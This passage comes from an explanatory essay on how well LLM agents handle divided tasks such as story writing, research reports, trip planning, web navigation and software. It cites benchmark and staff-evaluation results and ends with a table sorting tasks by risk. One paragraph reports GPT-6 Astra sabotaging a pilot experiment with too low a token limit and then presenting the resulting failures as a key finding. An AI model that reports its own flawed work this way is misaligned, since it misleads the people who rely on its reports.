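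Readers compared stories written with *Re3* to stories of similar length that the same model had written directly. The share judged to have a coherent overall plot was 14 percentage points higher with *Re3*, and the share judged to stick to the original premise was 20 points higher. The outline was only one of several aids, so it may account for only part of the gain. The model was also much weaker than current ones, which can write a coherent text of that length without help.

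Writing a story has loose preconditions, so a step can be completed even when it contradicts an earlier one. If a character uses a key in chapter 5 that somebody else took in chapter 3, a reader may not notice, and the author can fix either chapter. An agent that needed the missing key to open a real door would fail.

### Work that staff would send back

The five properties make mistakes less harmful, but they don't make the work good enough to use. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could produce usable work on its own tasks. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt at each task without human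 help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch's staff scored the models' work against the standard they set for one another, where 100% means they could safely hand the task over. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye call this a failure because they would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. They add that the models may have earned their points on the easier items.

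In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Every step could be carried out, and the report would have looked complete to a reader who didn't examine the setup. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to communicate much.

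Newer models also fell short. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard in November, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general ability.

Neither round compared divided with undivided work, so the results don't show that decomposition caused the failures. They do show that judging by degree takes more human effort. A validator can check a plan of several hundred steps in moments, but someone with the right skills has to read a research report to find out whether it is good. Hong and colleagues point out that a person still has to evaluate the work and fix each mistake. Revision that is easy for the agent may therefore take the reviewer a lot of work.

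Language models handle some narrow tasks well enough. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. In general, the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement, such as designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Loose requirements can therefore make a task harder to do well, even though they make it safer to delegate.

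### OpenAI's rates by type of task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the coding agents used by the company's researchers finish a task without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

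Success rates differed more between types of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Monitoring consists mostly of reading records and reporting what looks wrong. Code for serving models has to fit exactly into a large existing system, so one wrong assumption can break it.

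This difference fits the five properties, though it could also arise because serving code is harder. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents between March and October, so the rise alone doesn't show that the agents improved. Monitoring is also riskier than a briefing, because if the agent misses a fault and nobody else is watching, an expensive training run may continue for hours with the fault.

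### Strict constraints in plain language

An itinerary that goes over budget on the last day fails, because the traveller can't take the trip as planned. This makes it different from a briefing, although both are requested in ordinary language and produce a page of text.

TravelPlanner, a benchmark from 2024, tests this kind of task. An agent has to collect information about transport, hotels and restaurants and write a plan that meets the traveller's requirements as well as common-sense ones, such as a sensible route between cities. Zhang, Deik and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Multi-Constraints via Collaborative Language Agents*, divided the work among several agents:

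1. A manager splits the trip into subtasks and records which ones depend on others.
2. A supervisor rewrites each dependent subtask once the earlier results are in. For example, "finding a hotel in city B" becomes a search for a hotel in New York near the airport where the flight lands.
3. An executor carries out the subtask with a ReAct loop.
4. A deliverer combines all the results into a plan.

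The manager also sorts the constraints into two kinds. The result of a single subtask can satisfy a local constraint, while a global constraint depends on the results of two or more. In the €900 conference trip, three nights in the hotel is a local constraint, and the budget is a global one. An executor that searches only for hotels can ensure the stay is three nights, but it can't check whether the trip's total stays below €900, so the deliverer does that.

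On 308 test requests, the results were:

| Method | Common-sense checks passed | Plans that passed all of these checks | Plans that met every requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with ReAct | 77.6% | 7.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4, with the information supplied in advance | 91.4% | 45.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4, divided among agents | 91.5% | 50.0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-3.5, divided among agents | 57.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% |

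Dividing the work helped GPT-4 a great deal and GPT-3.5 hardly at all, so it could not make up for a model that was too weak for the subtasks. The table also shows that the results depend heavily on how the plans are judged. With divided work, GPT-4's plans passed more than nine in ten of the individual common-sense checks, but only half of the plans passed all of them, and fewer still also met the traveller's other requirements.

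Natural Plan, another 2024 benchmark, from Google DeepMind, puts all the flights, distances and calendars into the prompt so that models don't have to search for them. The tasks are to plan a trip through several cities, schedule a day of meetings or find a time when several people are free. GPT-4 solved 31.1% of the trip-planning tasks and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 34.8%. For trips with ten cities, every model solved fewer than 5%.

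These figures are out of date. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, Gemini 3 Flash solved between 84% and 98% of each kind of task without a planner, though GPT-5.4 failed most of the trip-planning tasks, probably because of how travel days are counted. The TravelPlanner results also come from models that are several generations old.

Strict constraints in plain language are therefore no longer a reason to expect frequent failure, at least when the prompt contains all the facts, but the output is still worth checking. If 7% of proposed meeting times are wrong, the user can't tell which ones from the text, but a short program can find them by comparing each time with everybody's calendar. Guaranteeing that the constraints are met takes little work for such tasks, because the facts are already in a form that a program can read.

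### Web navigation

Websites are harder because the agent sees one page at a time and often has to guess what comes next. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) separated the plan from its execution in 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a video game shop and setting it as the user's home store. For some runs, they gave the agent a hand-corrected plan based on steps that human experts had marked as essential.

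Even with these plans, GPT-5 nano finished all the subgoals in only 38.5% of cases and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. All three are small models, and an LLM judged their success, so the rates are weak evidence of what the best current agents can do. They do show that an agent can have a good decomposition and still fail to carry out the steps.

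Many of the errors were hallucinated steps. When GPT-5 nano jumped directly to a web address, the address didn't exist 32% of the time. About a third of all its actions changed nothing on the page. When the agent had to name both the action and the part of the page to use, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with only 2% when it picked from a numbered list of available actions. This list worked much like the list of permitted steps in simulated homes and had the same limit, because an agent that didn't know what to do often picked an arbitrary action that was possible but useless.

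The model's plans averaged 5.5 subgoals, compared with 3.0 for the human plans. When the model was asked to write its plans in PDDL, the average fell to 4.4, and the share of steps that matched nothing in the human plan fell from 29.4% to 15.4%. PDDL states the preconditions and effects of each step, but the model wrote these itself, so they could not guarantee that a website would behave as described.

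The agent succeeded substantially more often when it was allowed to replan once after exploring the site. The new plans resembled the human ones less than the old plans had, but the agent could carry out more of their steps. Aghzal and colleagues recommend that agents also be able to signal uncertainty, for example by asking a question, instead of having to click on something at every step. This could matter more than a better plan on a shopping or booking site, where an arbitrary click may place an order.

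### Software

Writing software falls between preparing a briefing and making a booking. The work is hard to divide because its steps have strict preconditions (a program can't call a function that doesn't exist) and a change in one file often requires a change in another. Anthropic notes that most coding has fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. In the equal-budget tests, every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent at repairing software.

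An agent can work on a separate copy of the code that the developer can throw away. Tests can check the result without a person reading every line. They partly serve as a validator, although they examine what the finished program does and not whether each of the agent's steps was sensible.

An agent with a low success rate is more useful when reliable tests can check its work. Suppose that an agent writes correct serving code 25% of the time, that the tests catch every failure, and that attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of four attempts works is then 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. The actual figure would be lower because real attempts aren't independent, and an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. If the agent wrote research reports with the same success rate, somebody would have to read all four versions to find the good one.

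Passing the tests guarantees only the behavior they cover. If no test checks how a booking program handles two customers who want the last seat, the agent's code can sell the seat twice and still pass. Once the developer releases the code, a mistake can charge real customers or delete real data, and discarding the agent's copy won't undo the damage.

### Sorting tasks by their properties

The same goal can change its place when the last step changes. An itinerary is a draft until the agent books it, and an email is a draft until the agent sends it. A developer can therefore often let an agent prepare the work freely and put the checks just before the step that takes effect. In the table below, tasks further down generally have more need of such checks:

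| Task | Strict preconditions | Order of steps | Judging the result | Revision | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing on a city | Few | Loose | By degree, by a reader | Cheap | Stay in a draft |
| List of company board members | Few | Loose | Name by name, against sources | Cheap | Stay in a draft |
| Summary of a long document | Few | Mostly loose | By degree, by somebody who knows the document | Cheap | Stay in a draft |
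| Software change in a separate copy | Many | Partly fixed | By tests, as far as they go | Cheap before release | Stay in a draft until release |
| Itinerary within a budget | Many | Partly fixed | All or nothing, largely by a program | Cheap before booking | Stay in a draft until booking |
| Purchase on a website | Many | Mostly fixed | All or nothing, from the order record | Sometimes costly | Immediate |
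| Booked conference trip | Many | Partly fixed | All or nothing, from the booking records | Costly or impossible | Immediate |
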